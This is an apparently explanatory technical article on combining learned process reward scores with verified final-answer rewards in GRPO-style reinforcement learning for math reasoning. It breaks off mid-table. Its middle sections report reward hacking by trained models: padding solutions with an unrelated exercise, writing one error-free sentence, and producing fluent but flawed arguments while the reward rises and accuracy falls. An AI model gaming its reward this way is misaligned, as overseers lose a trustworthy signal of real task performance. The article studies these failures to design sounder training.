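# Combining Learned Process Scores with Verified Final-Answer Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

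## Outcome rewards, process scores and the group-based policy update

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers of large language models use it to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the final answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training shifts the model towards the solutions that passed. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used rewards for correct answers and for keeping to a format to raise a model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

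A reward based only on whether the final answer is right is hard to exploit, but it carries little information. A solution may run to thousands of words, and the reward does not distinguish a sound argument from a lucky guess, or a nearly correct solution from nonsense. A second language model can score the reasoning in more detail, but its scores are sometimes wrong. The model being trained can then learn to get high scores without solving more problems, which researchers call reward hacking. Methods that combine the two signals try to use the detail of the learned score without letting it outweigh correctness.

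### From a reward to a change in the model

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this in reinforcement learning terms, with the model as the policy, the prompt and the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. A complete solution sampled from the model is a response, also called a rollout or trajectory. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

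Training aims to raise the reward that the model earns on average. The policy gradient is the rule that turns this aim into a change of the model's parameters:

change in parameters ∝ average over responses of R × ∇ log π(response | prompt)

Here R is the reward, π(response | prompt) is the probability of the response under the current model, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make that response more likely. The procedure samples a response, computes that direction, and moves the parameters along it by an amount proportional to the reward, so a response with a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged.

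The rule gives noisy updates when it uses the raw reward. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) restates the standard remedy, which is to multiply by R − b instead of R, where b is a baseline. Subtracting b reduces the variance of the updates. It leaves their average direction unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one and a constant push on all of them cancels out. The usual choice for b is the average reward. If that average is 0.25, a correct response with reward 1 has a multiplier of +0.75 and an incorrect one with reward 0 has −0.25, so the update directly lowers the probability of incorrect responses. This multiplier is the simplest form of the advantage, the number that sets how strongly an update makes a response more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative).

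### What the verifier checks

The outcome reward, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, comes from a verifier, a program that checks the final answer against a reference. For the mathematics problems in *DeepSeek-R1*, the model had to put its answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could find it. For programming problems, the verifier ran the code on prepared test cases.

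Even checking a final answer against a reference can produce errors. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, took the last boxed expression of each response, or failing that a phrase such as "answer is" or the last line, and compared it with the reference under four sets of rules. The strictest required identical strings. The most permissive accepted numbers within a small tolerance and treated fractions, percentages and reordered sets as equivalent. On 5,556 answers that people had also judged, exact matching agreed with the human verdict 75.9% of the time, and matching after cleaning up spaces and typesetting commands agreed 89.5% of the time. The sample deliberately included answers on which the rules disagreed, so errors should be less frequent in ordinary training. Across the full set of 24,998 prompts, swapping one set of rules for another flipped the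 sign of at least one advantage in at most 0.83% of cases.

However, Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors on responses to the same prompt, perhaps partly because a rule that misjudges a square root in one response also misjudges it in the others. A method that protects correctness from the process score still inherits these errors, because it counts an answer as correct whenever the verifier accepts it.

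### Comparing responses within a group

The baseline requires an estimate of the average reward for each prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older standard algorithm, trains a second network to supply it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which needs no second network. For each prompt the model samples a group of G responses, and the group's own average reward is the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and *DeepSeek-R1* groups of 16, while many smaller experiments use 8. The advantage of response i is

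Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

This operation is group standardization. Every token of response i receives the same Aᵢ. The full training objective also clips the ratio between each token's new and old probability, which limits how much one batch of responses can change the model. It usually includes a KL term, which penalizes moving away from a reference copy of the model.

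With rewards of 0 and 1 the formula becomes very simple. Let p be the fraction of the group that is correct. The mean reward is then p, so a correct response lies 1 − p above the mean and an incorrect one lies p below it. The variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which equals p(1 − p). Dividing by its square root gives the result that Li and colleagues derive:

correct responses: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = +√((1 − p)/p)

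incorrect responses: −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

These two values differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This gap is at least 2, because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, with equality at p = 1/2.

Take a group of 8 responses, 2 of them correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The pushes balance: two at +1.73 against six at −0.58. Other groups of 8 look like this:

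| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 3.02 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 2.31 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 3.02 |
| 8 | 0 | – | – |

In a group, a rare success gets a large positive advantage and a rare failure gets a large negative one. Scaling the raw reward has no effect. If a correct answer earned 100 points instead of 1, the mean and standard deviation would grow by the same factor and the advantages would stay the same. This is harmless with a single reward, but it matters a great deal once a learned process score is added, because standardization amplifies any differences within the group, even small ones that come only from the learned score.

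Some implementations divide by the sample standard deviation, which, as *SPPO* (2026) notes, is larger than the population standard deviation by a factor of √(G/(G − 1)). In a group of 8, this shrinks the advantages by about 6%, to +1.62 and −0.54 in the example, and lowers the smallest possible gap between them from 2 to 1.87.

### Two gaps in the outcome reward

The top and bottom rows of the table show one weakness. A group is mixed if it contains both correct and incorrect responses, and uniform if all its responses are correct or all are incorrect. In a uniform group every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no learning signal for that problem. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) is named after this effect. The KL term can still move the parameters, but only back towards the reference copy.

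The chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect responses depends on the prompt's difficulty. If each of G responses is correct with probability q, this chance is 1 − qᴳ − (1 − q)ᴳ. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this formula to explain why hard questions so often provide no learning signal. With 8 responses, the chance is 99% at q = 0.5, 90% at q = 0.25 and just under 8% at q = 0.01. For very hard problems, it is approximately G × q.

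Real training sets contain many such problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports the share of prompts on which every sampled response failed, using Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share was 45.6% on MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, and 82.9% on the harder DAPO-MATH. A model nearly five times as large did only slightly better, at 41.7% and 79.2%. One pass of GRPO over the data lowered the smaller model's shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

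When all the responses in a group are correct, outcome rewards also give no training signal, because every response has zero advantage. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards after removing unsolvable problems from the training set. The share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% over the run, as more groups became entirely correct. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090. The timing is consistent with the model having run out of signal, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

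Xin found that 65% to 67% of groups were uniform, depending on the verifier's rules, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard mathematics problems. If every problem had been equally difficult, the formula above would have predicted about 10%. But problems in a set vary in difficulty, and those that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails yield uniform groups almost every time. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much of a batch is useful.

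Groups with uniform rewards can still produce an update without process scores. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* proposes a fixed advantage of +1 for every correct response and −1 for every incorrect one, regardless of the rest of the group. The update for an all-incorrect group then lowers the probability of every response in it. But a solution that went wrong in its last line gets the same advantage as one that went wrong at the start. Distinguishing them requires some judgement of the reasoning.

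The other weakness, which also affects mixed groups, is that every token of a response gets the same credit. Suppose one of the six incorrect responses in the example contains nine sound steps and an arithmetic slip in the tenth. All ten steps receive −0.58. Sound steps also appear in correct responses, where they receive +1.73, so averaging over many samples tends to correct the credit, but the process is slow and noisy when solutions are long. Averaging also fails where bad reasoning regularly leads to the right answer. If two errors in a response cancel, both receive +1.73. The outcome reward cannot distinguish such a flawed correct response, which has the right final answer but invalid reasoning, from a correct response with valid reasoning.

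### Process scores and where they come from

The size of that problem was an early reason for scoring the reasoning itself. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison, using grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. A model that learned from final answers alone got 23.5% of the problems wrong, compared with 22.3% for one that learned to imitate human worked solutions, but their reasoning differed more. Among problems with the right final answer, annotators found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. The best systems, which also used learned reward models to select solutions, reduced this to between 3.4% and 3.8%. The ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the annotators checked only 200 problems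 per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% figure falls to 7.9% if only errors that both raters saw are counted, and rises to 31.7% if errors that either rater saw are included.

Six months later at OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made a stronger case in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using a more capable base model, the harder MATH problems and far more human feedback. People labelled individual steps of generated solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A model trained on these labels then picked the best of many candidate solutions for each test problem. Its picks were correct 78.2% of the time, well ahead of both majority voting and a model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so it could not adapt to the scorer.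 Choosing from a fixed set of candidates is an easier test for a scorer than serving as a reward.

A learned model of this kind is a process reward model, or PRM, and its rating of the reasoning is a process score. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the common form. After each step t the PRM reads the prompt and all steps so far and outputs a number rₜ between 0 and 1. If people or a program have labelled the step y = 1 for good or y = 0 for bad, training minimizes

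−y log rₜ − (1 − y) log(1 − rₜ)

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 on a good step and 2.30 on a bad one, so confident mistakes incur a large penalty. Other PRMs are generative and write a critique of the step before scoring it, often using the relative probability of the words "yes" and "no".

PRMs differ most in where their labels come from, and therefore in what a high score means. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake in each solution. Steps before the mistake were labelled correct, and that step and all later ones were labelled incorrect. These labels reflect fairly directly whether the steps are valid, but they require skilled annotators, and Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 labels for training.

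In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human labelers with sampling. A language model writes 8 completions of a partial solution, and a program checks their final answers. The step's soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. With 3 successes out of 8, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Sampling let them label roughly 440,000 solutions, but the labels measure whether the right answer is still reachable, not whether the step is valid. A wrong step gets a hard label of 1 if one completion recovers from it, and a valid opening gets 0 if the problem is too difficult for the completing model. The scores were still useful. PPO with step rewards from this PRM raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, compared with 81.8% using a learned model that scored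 only whole solutions. Wang and colleagues did not compare these step rewards with a verifier's reward in PPO.

A third source, an existing language model used as a judge, needs no step labels. Tan and colleagues gave such a model the problem, a reference solution, the response and a written rubric, and asked for an analysis followed by one score for the whole response: 1 for fully correct reasoning, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. This method is easy to set up, but the meaning of the score depends on how closely the judge follows the rubric. Newer work, such as *LeanPRM* (2026), derives step labels from a formal proof checker and uses them to train a model that reads ordinary mathematical prose.

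*DeepSeekMath* already included a way to use step scores in GRPO. It standardizes the scores of all steps in the group together, then gives each token an advantage equal to the sum of the standardized scores from its own step onwards. If a response has three steps with standardized scores of +0.5, +0.2 and −1.0, their tokens get advantages of −0.3, −0.8 and −1.0. The third step, which contains the error, now gets the lowest advantage, and a group of all-incorrect responses can produce nonzero advantages. But the formula no longer includes the verifier's result, so an incorrect response with high-scoring steps can get higher advantages than a correct one. DeepSeek left learned scores out of the reasoning rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* because it had seen models exploit them.

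### Three tests of whether correctness dominates

Once the outcome reward is restored alongside the process score, correctness can dominate in at least three senses, and a method can satisfy one but not another.

A method passes the order test if every correct response in a group gets a higher advantage than every incorrect one. It passes the sign test if no incorrect response gets a positive advantage and no correct response gets a negative one. It passes the optimum test if the best policy under the combined reward is still a best policy under the outcome reward alone. GRPO with a 0/1 reward passes all three.

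In a mixed group, the sign test on advantages is stricter than the order test. If all correct responses have advantages at or above zero and all incorrect ones at or below it, the order is also right, apart from ties at zero. But the order can be right when the signs are wrong. For example, suppose the process score changes the advantages in the group of 8 so that the two correct responses get +2.2 and +0.9, one incorrect response gets +0.3 and the other five get −0.68 each. Every correct response still ranks above every incorrect one, yet the update makes an incorrect response more likely. In a group with no correct responses, the order test does not apply, but any process score centred on the group's mean gives at least one incorrect response a positive advantage unless all the scores are equal. This may be acceptable if the response it favours really was closer to a solution.

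A combined reward can pass the order test in every group and still favor a less accurate policy. Suppose the combined reward is the outcome reward (1 if correct, 0 if not) plus 0.4 times a process score between 0 and 1. Correct responses always rank higher, because they receive at least 1 and incorrect ones receive at most 0.4. Suppose also that the model can write in one of two styles. A terse style is correct 60% of the time with an average process score of 0.2, so its average reward is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. An elaborate style is correct 50% of the time with an average process score of 0.9, so its average reward is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86. If the model cannot combine the terse style's accuracy with the elaborate style's process scores, the best policy under the combined reward is the less accurate, elaborate one.

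The opposite failure is also possible. Adding a random number that averages zero to each response's reward leaves every policy's average reward unchanged, so the optimum is unchanged too. But within a particular group, the random numbers can give an incorrect response a higher reward than a correct one.

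## How training on process scores goes wrong

The simplest way to train on a process score is to use it as the entire reward, in place of the verifier's result. Experiments that do this show what a learned score encourages when nothing else constrains it. The problems start with mistakes that a PRM makes on ordinary solutions, before any model has trained against it.

### High scores for wrong solutions

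A wrong solution can look much like a right one. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), which describes a training method called PROGRS, gives an example. The problem is to find the largest value of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) over positive numbers, which is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.809. The model assumed that all four numbers are equal, which gives 0.75, and supported this with plausible inequalities and consistent algebra. The solution's process score was 0.736 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a mean of about 0.56 across incorrect responses.

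Not all of that 0.56 is error, because a wrong solution may contain many sound steps. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues averaged the step scores of each response, with a deduction where neighbouring scores varied sharply. If nine good steps score 0.9 and a bad tenth scores 0.1, the plain average is 0.82, although each of the PRM's step scores is reasonable. But a reward of 0.82 for a wrong answer is a problem whether it comes from scoring errors or from averaging.

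PRMs also tend to score individual steps too high. *Know What You Don't Know*, a 2025 paper on PRM calibration, treats a step's score as the probability that continuing from that step leads to the correct final answer. In a calibrated PRM, steps that score 0.7 would lead to a correct answer 70% of the time. Leading PRMs often overestimate this probability.

Uniform overestimation does no harm in GRPO, because adding 0.2 to every score in a group also raises the group's mean by 0.2 and leaves the advantages unchanged. The damage comes from uneven errors, where a fluent wrong response scores higher than a plainer correct one.

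Such errors become more common as problems get harder. In the VeriGate experiments, Agrawal and colleagues multiplied the step scores of each response and compared the products for correct and incorrect responses. The products matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. The match was worse on OlympiadBench and worse still on DAPO-MATH, where many correct responses also had low products. Multiplication may explain some of these low products, since fifteen steps scored at 0.95 give a product of only 0.46. The pattern is still a problem because the verifier gives the least signal on hard problems, where a process score would help most.

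One source of leniency is the training data. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) examined PRM800K, the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. About 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. When a PRM can't distinguish sound steps from unsound ones, it gets a lower average loss by rating them as more likely correct than incorrect. The table below gives the share of correct and incorrect steps that several scorers classified properly on PRMBench, a PRM test set.

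| Scorer | Correct steps recognized | Incorrect steps recognized |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

Qwen-PRM-7B, the main PRM in the VeriGate experiments, accepts about 69% of incorrect steps. Such leniency is common among PRMs, but GenPRM-7B has the opposite fault and rejects almost half of the correct steps.

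Accepting wrong solutions usually does more damage than rejecting right ones. Suppose that a fraction p of responses is correct, and that a scorer accepts all of these along with a fraction α of the incorrect ones. As *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* shows, picking an accepted response from a very large sample gives a correct one with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.2 and α = 0.3, this probability is 0.2/0.44, or 45%, and further sampling does not raise it. If a scorer's only error is rejecting some correct responses, the probability eventually reaches 100%, because every response it accepts is correct. Real scorers make both errors, and then rejecting correct responses also lowers the maximum probability. If the scorer in the example also rejects half of the correct responses, the maximum falls to 0.1/0.34, or 29%.

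### What training does to the errors

Selection can only choose among responses that a model already writes, whereas training changes what it writes. For a reward r and a KL term with weight β, the best policy has a known form:

π\*(step) ∝ π_ref(step) × exp(r(step)/β)

Here π_ref is the reference copy of the model. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference copy is equally likely to write either of two next steps, one sound and one flawed. If the sound step scores 0.5 and the flawed one 0.9, the best policy writes the flawed step e⁴ ≈ 55 times as often as the sound one. An error of 0.4 in the score therefore raises the flawed step's probability from 50% to about 98%.

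Tan and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the rubric scores alone, using OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Over the first 300 steps, accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 32.8% to 44.0%, not far below the 46.3% peak with outcome rewards. Between steps 300 and 600, responses grew much longer while accuracy stalled and then declined. Between steps 600 and 700, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4%, while the training reward rose to its maximum of 1.0.

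The judge gave higher ratings to responses that looked thorough, and group standardization turned this preference into a strong training signal. If seven responses to a problem score 0.5 and a longer eighth one scores 1, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, whether or not it is correct. Under the verifier, a response gets the same advantage when it is the only correct one among eight.

The end state is also hard to leave, because the reward stops changing the model once every response in a group scores 1. Tan and colleagues had set the weight of the KL term to zero, so nothing pulled the model back towards its starting point either. A KL term might have slowed the collapse, but they did not test this.

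The collapsed model still wrote tidy mathematics. Tan and colleagues gave it a competition problem that asks for all positive integers n such that n² + 1 divides n! + 1, and sampled three responses. Each began with sensible work, but after 1,500 to 2,000 tokens switched to the same unrelated exercise, finding the t that makes the vectors (t, 1) and (1, −2) perpendicular. Each then gave 2 as the final answer instead of the correct answer, n = 1.

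Under the rubric, the judge should have given 0 to any solution that does not address the problem. Tan and colleagues infer that it rated the filler highly anyway, which is consistent with a training reward of 1.0. The untrained base model had solved this problem in all three attempts, so in this case training had displaced a skill the model already had, although Tan and colleagues describe the switch as something the model does when it is stuck. On an easier number theory problem, the collapsed model still answered correctly in all three attempts, but its responses were about three times as long as those of the model trained on outcome rewards.

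On problems that a model almost never solves, accuracy has little room to fall and may not reveal the exploit, so Agrawal and colleagues used a second scorer. They trained one model with Qwen-PRM-7B in place of the verifier and another with VeriGate, which uses the PRM only when every response in a group is incorrect. They then scored both models' responses with Qwen-PRM-7B and with the Math-Shepherd PRM, which was not used in training.

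| Training method | PRM used in training | Outside PRM | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM replaces the verifier | 0.508 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 0.016 |

The first model's high score almost disappears under the outside PRM, which suggests that the model had learned the peculiarities of one scorer. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that VeriGate's reasoning is better. The evidence for that is weaker, because neither model is correct more often and the outside PRM also makes errors. Wrong responses that scored highly under the training PRM were also longer, in both words and steps, than those that scored poorly.

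The loss in accuracy from such training varied widely. With the full MATH training set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14.2% on MATH-500 when the PRM replaced the verifier, compared with 39.8% under ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.0% with the PRM and 61.7% with ordinary GRPO. Model size may not explain why the larger model lost so little, because its training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which limits how much training can change the model.

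A flawed process score can be better than none when the verifier marks nearly every answer wrong. Agrawal and colleagues trained the small model only on 2,969 MATH problems that it had entirely failed. It scored 36.4% on MATH-500 with the PRM reward alone and 20.0% with the outcome reward.

### Different scorers, different exploits

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, set out four criteria for a robust PRM:

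- **Style invariance:** rewording a solution without changing its mathematics should leave the score unchanged.
- **Logic sensitivity:** corrupting the logic should lower the score substantially.
- **Adversarial resistance:** adding text designed to raise the score should not make an invalid solution score highly.
- **Optimization alignment:** a model trained to maximize the score should become more accurate.

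To test the last criterion, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2024 AIME problems, using only a PRM's score as the reward. They did this with two PRMs, one from Skywork and one from Qwen. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of eventual success, so the reward was its score at the last step. The Qwen PRM is designed to find the first error, so the reward was its lowest step score.

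With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. Tiwari and colleagues then measured how much of the gain came from style. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the untrained model's responses scored 0.246 on average and the trained model's 0.641. When they reworded the trained model's responses without changing the mathematics, the average dropped to 0.472. This drop of 0.169 is 43% of the 0.395 gain. The other 57% survived rewording, but that doesn't show better reasoning, since almost all the answers were still wrong. These problems are very hard for such a small model, so the experiment is better evidence that reward can rise without accuracy than that training lowers accuracy.

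With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The model had learned to write only one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is perfect.

These exploits look quite different from one another. One model padded its solutions with an unrelated exercise, another wrote elaborate but flawed arguments, and a third wrote no mathematics at all. When the reward is a sum of step scores, a model can also earn more by repeating steps. This variety makes it difficult to block exploits one at a time. For example, a length penalty might have slowed the growth in response length in the run by Tan and colleagues, but it would have favoured the sentence that contained no mathematics.

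### Building a better scorer

One possible fix is to improve the scorer. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* proposes training it on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution, one correct and one incorrect. The loss is −log σ(r_correct − r_incorrect), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it directly penalizes ranking the incorrect step higher. On PRMBench, it reduced the share of incorrect steps that the scorer accepts from 69.3% to 47.1%, a large but incomplete improvement.

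Rewards from a good enough PRM can sometimes work better than rewards from the verifier, but in *ScalePRM* (2025) the outcome depended heavily on the PRM's design. *ScalePRM* trained a PRM that writes out its reasoning before it judges a solution's steps. Reinforcement learning on this PRM's rewards reached an average of 41.1% on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, compared with 38% for rewards based on reference answers and 34.0% for rewards from a PRM that judged the steps without writing out its reasoning.

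Miscalibration does not always lead to reward hacking. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a learned judge that estimates the probability that an answer is right. On hard problems the judge gave an average reward of 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct. But it ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above an incorrect one 89% of the time, and there was no sign of hacking. Answers to MATH-500 problems averaged 837 tokens before training and 833 after. Among wrong answers, longer ones tended to score lower, so padding would not have raised the reward.

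### Updating the scorer during training

A scorer that starts out accurate can become inaccurate as the model being trained gradually writes solutions unlike those the scorer learned from. Continually retraining the scorer on the model's latest responses can counter this, but ordinary PRMs would need new step labels for every batch, and estimating them by sampling takes about ten times as many responses. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIME, a method that retrains the scorer without these labels, using only the verifier's results.

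The scorer is an implicit PRM, a design from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). It is a language model π_φ, and the score of a response compares the response's probability under this model with its probability under a fixed reference model:

r_φ(response) = β log [π_φ(response) / π_ref(response)]

In this formula β is a constant that sets the scale of the score. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, with one term for each token:

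r_φ(token t) = β log [π_φ(token t | earlier text) / π_ref(token t | earlier text)]

With β = 0.1, a token with probability 0.6 under the scorer and 0.3 under the reference model gets a score of 0.1 × log 2 = +0.069. A token with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4 gets 0.1 × log 0.25 = −0.139.

Training the scorer requires one label for each response, the verifier's result y. The loss is the same as for an ordinary PRM, with σ(r_φ(response)) in place of the step score. It pushes the total score up for correct responses and down for incorrect ones. The policy, the scorer and the reference model all start as copies of the same model, so every token initially scores zero. Each round of training then goes as follows:

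1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the verifier marks them.
2. A filter removes some prompts on the basis of how many of their responses were correct.
3. The scorer assigns a reward to every token.
4. The scorer trains on the same responses, with the verifier's marks as labels.
5. The algorithm combines both rewards into advantages and updates the policy.

In the simplest version, the advantage of a token is the outcome reward plus the sum of the token rewards from that point on:

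Aₜ = y + r_φ(token t) + r_φ(token t + 1) + … + r_φ(last token)

A token in an incorrect response gets an advantage of +0.3 if the remaining token rewards add up to +0.3. The formula doesn't limit this sum, so PRIME is not guaranteed to pass the sign test or the order test. The scorer's training protects against this by continually pushing the totals of incorrect responses below zero.

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with outcome rewards alone, starting from a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model they had fine-tuned on worked solutions. PRIME raised the final training reward from the verifier by 6.9% and reached the outcome-only run's final reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so PRIME needed about half the time to reach that reward. In a longer run of 800 steps, its average test accuracy was 3.7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and 4.4% higher with 16 responses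 per prompt instead of 4. The headline gain of 15.1% over the fine-tuned starting model is larger because it includes the effect of the outcome reward.

Updating the scorer during the run made a clear difference. Cui and colleagues also trained a scorer in advance on 500,000 additional responses and kept it frozen during the run. At first it could tell correct responses from incorrect ones well, but its accuracy fell steadily as the policy changed, while that of the updated scorers rose. A scorer that started as a plain copy of the fine-tuned model even led to better results than the specially trained one.

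Updating the scorer helps against exploits that produce wrong answers. Suppose the policy began to insert the vector exercise from the run by Tan and colleagues. The verifier would mark the final answer wrong, the response would enter the scorer's training data with the label 0, and the next update would lower the score of such text.

Updating the scorer gives it no information about whether a step is valid, because the loss depends only on a response's total score. The loss is the same whether the first half of a response scores +2 and the second half 0, or the reverse, so how the scorer divides the total among steps depends on what it has learned from other responses. A response that reaches the correct answer through flawed steps has the label 1, so training raises its score despite the errors. Cui and colleagues measured the scorer's accuracy by comparing whole-response scores with the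 verifier's results, which does not test the scores of individual steps either.

*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which the token rewards fit the training data as well as explicit PRMs do but often generalize poorly. Frequent updates should reduce this problem by keeping the training data close to what the policy currently writes. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) also calls for implicit rewards that reflect the quality of individual steps more faithfully. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that adding step labels from Math-Shepherd brought no further improvement. Those labels also come from final answers, so the test added little independent information about validity and doesn't show that step labels are unnecessary.

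Cui and colleagues also tried using PRIME's scorer only as a baseline, subtracting the sum of the token rewards up to that point from the outcome reward. This did much worse than using the token rewards as rewards. The rewards still to come equal the response's total score, r_φ(response), minus the rewards so far, so the two versions differ by exactly that total, which is the same for every token. The better version's advantage over the baseline version therefore comes from the scorer's rating of the whole response, not from finer credit for individual steps. The better version also depends on the scorer being right, because an added reward can change which policy is best, while a baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged.

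## Adding a weighted process score to the outcome reward

A simple way to bring the verifier back into the reward is to average its result with the process score:

R = (1 − b) × outcome + b × process score

Here the outcome is 1 or 0, the process score is the mean of the response's step scores and lies between 0 and 1, and b is a fixed weight. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025), which introduces a PRM for long chains of reasoning, uses a reward of this form and then standardizes the rewards within each group as usual. Setting b = 0 gives ordinary GRPO, and setting b = 1 leaves only the process score.

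### When correct responses rank first

A correct response earns at least 1 − b, and an incorrect one earns at most b. Correct responses are therefore certain to outrank incorrect ones only if b is below one half. At one half, a correct response with a process score of 0 ties with an incorrect one with a process score of 1.

When b is above one half, an incorrect response earns a higher reward than a correct one if its process score is higher by more than (1 − b)/b. At b = 0.8, the difference must be more than 0.25. The wrong solution to the four-number problem, which has a process score of 0.736, would earn 0.8 × 0.736 = 0.59. A correct solution with a process score of 0.45 would earn 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.56. Standardizing the rewards within a group doesn't change their order.

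The sign test requires a much smaller weight. The worst case is a group of G responses in which the only correct one has a process score of 0, one incorrect response has a score of 1, and the other incorrect responses score 0. The rewards add up to (1 − b) + b = 1, so their mean is 1/G. The high-scoring incorrect response gets a reward of b, so its advantage is positive whenever b exceeds 1/G. A weight of at most 1/G therefore passes the sign test in every mixed group. This limit is 0.125 for groups of 8 and 0.0625 for groups of 16.

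No positive weight b guarantees passing the optimum test. If one policy's average process score is higher than another's by d, it can be less accurate by up to d × b/(1 − b) and still earn a higher average reward. With d = 0.4, it can be less accurate by up to 40 percentage points at b = 0.5, 10 points at b = 0.2 and about 2 points at b = 0.05. A small weight therefore looks fairly safe when judged by average reward.

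### Why a small weight protects less than it seems

GRPO doesn't use the average reward directly, and its standardization undoes the weight in uniform groups. If every response in a group has the same outcome, the term (1 − b) × outcome is a constant, and subtracting the mean removes it. What remains of response i's reward is b × (sᵢ − mean of s), where s is the process score. The standard deviation of the rewards is b × (standard deviation of s). Dividing one by the other gives

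Aᵢ = (sᵢ − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

The weight has cancelled. The learned score sets the advantages alone and at full size, however small b is.

To illustrate the formula with hypothetical numbers, suppose that all 8 responses to a problem are wrong. Two have a process score of 0.4, five have 0.5 and one has 0.7.

| Process score | Number of responses | Reward at b = 0.05 | Reward at b = 0.5 | Advantage at either weight |
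|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.20 | −1.15 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.35 | +2.31 |

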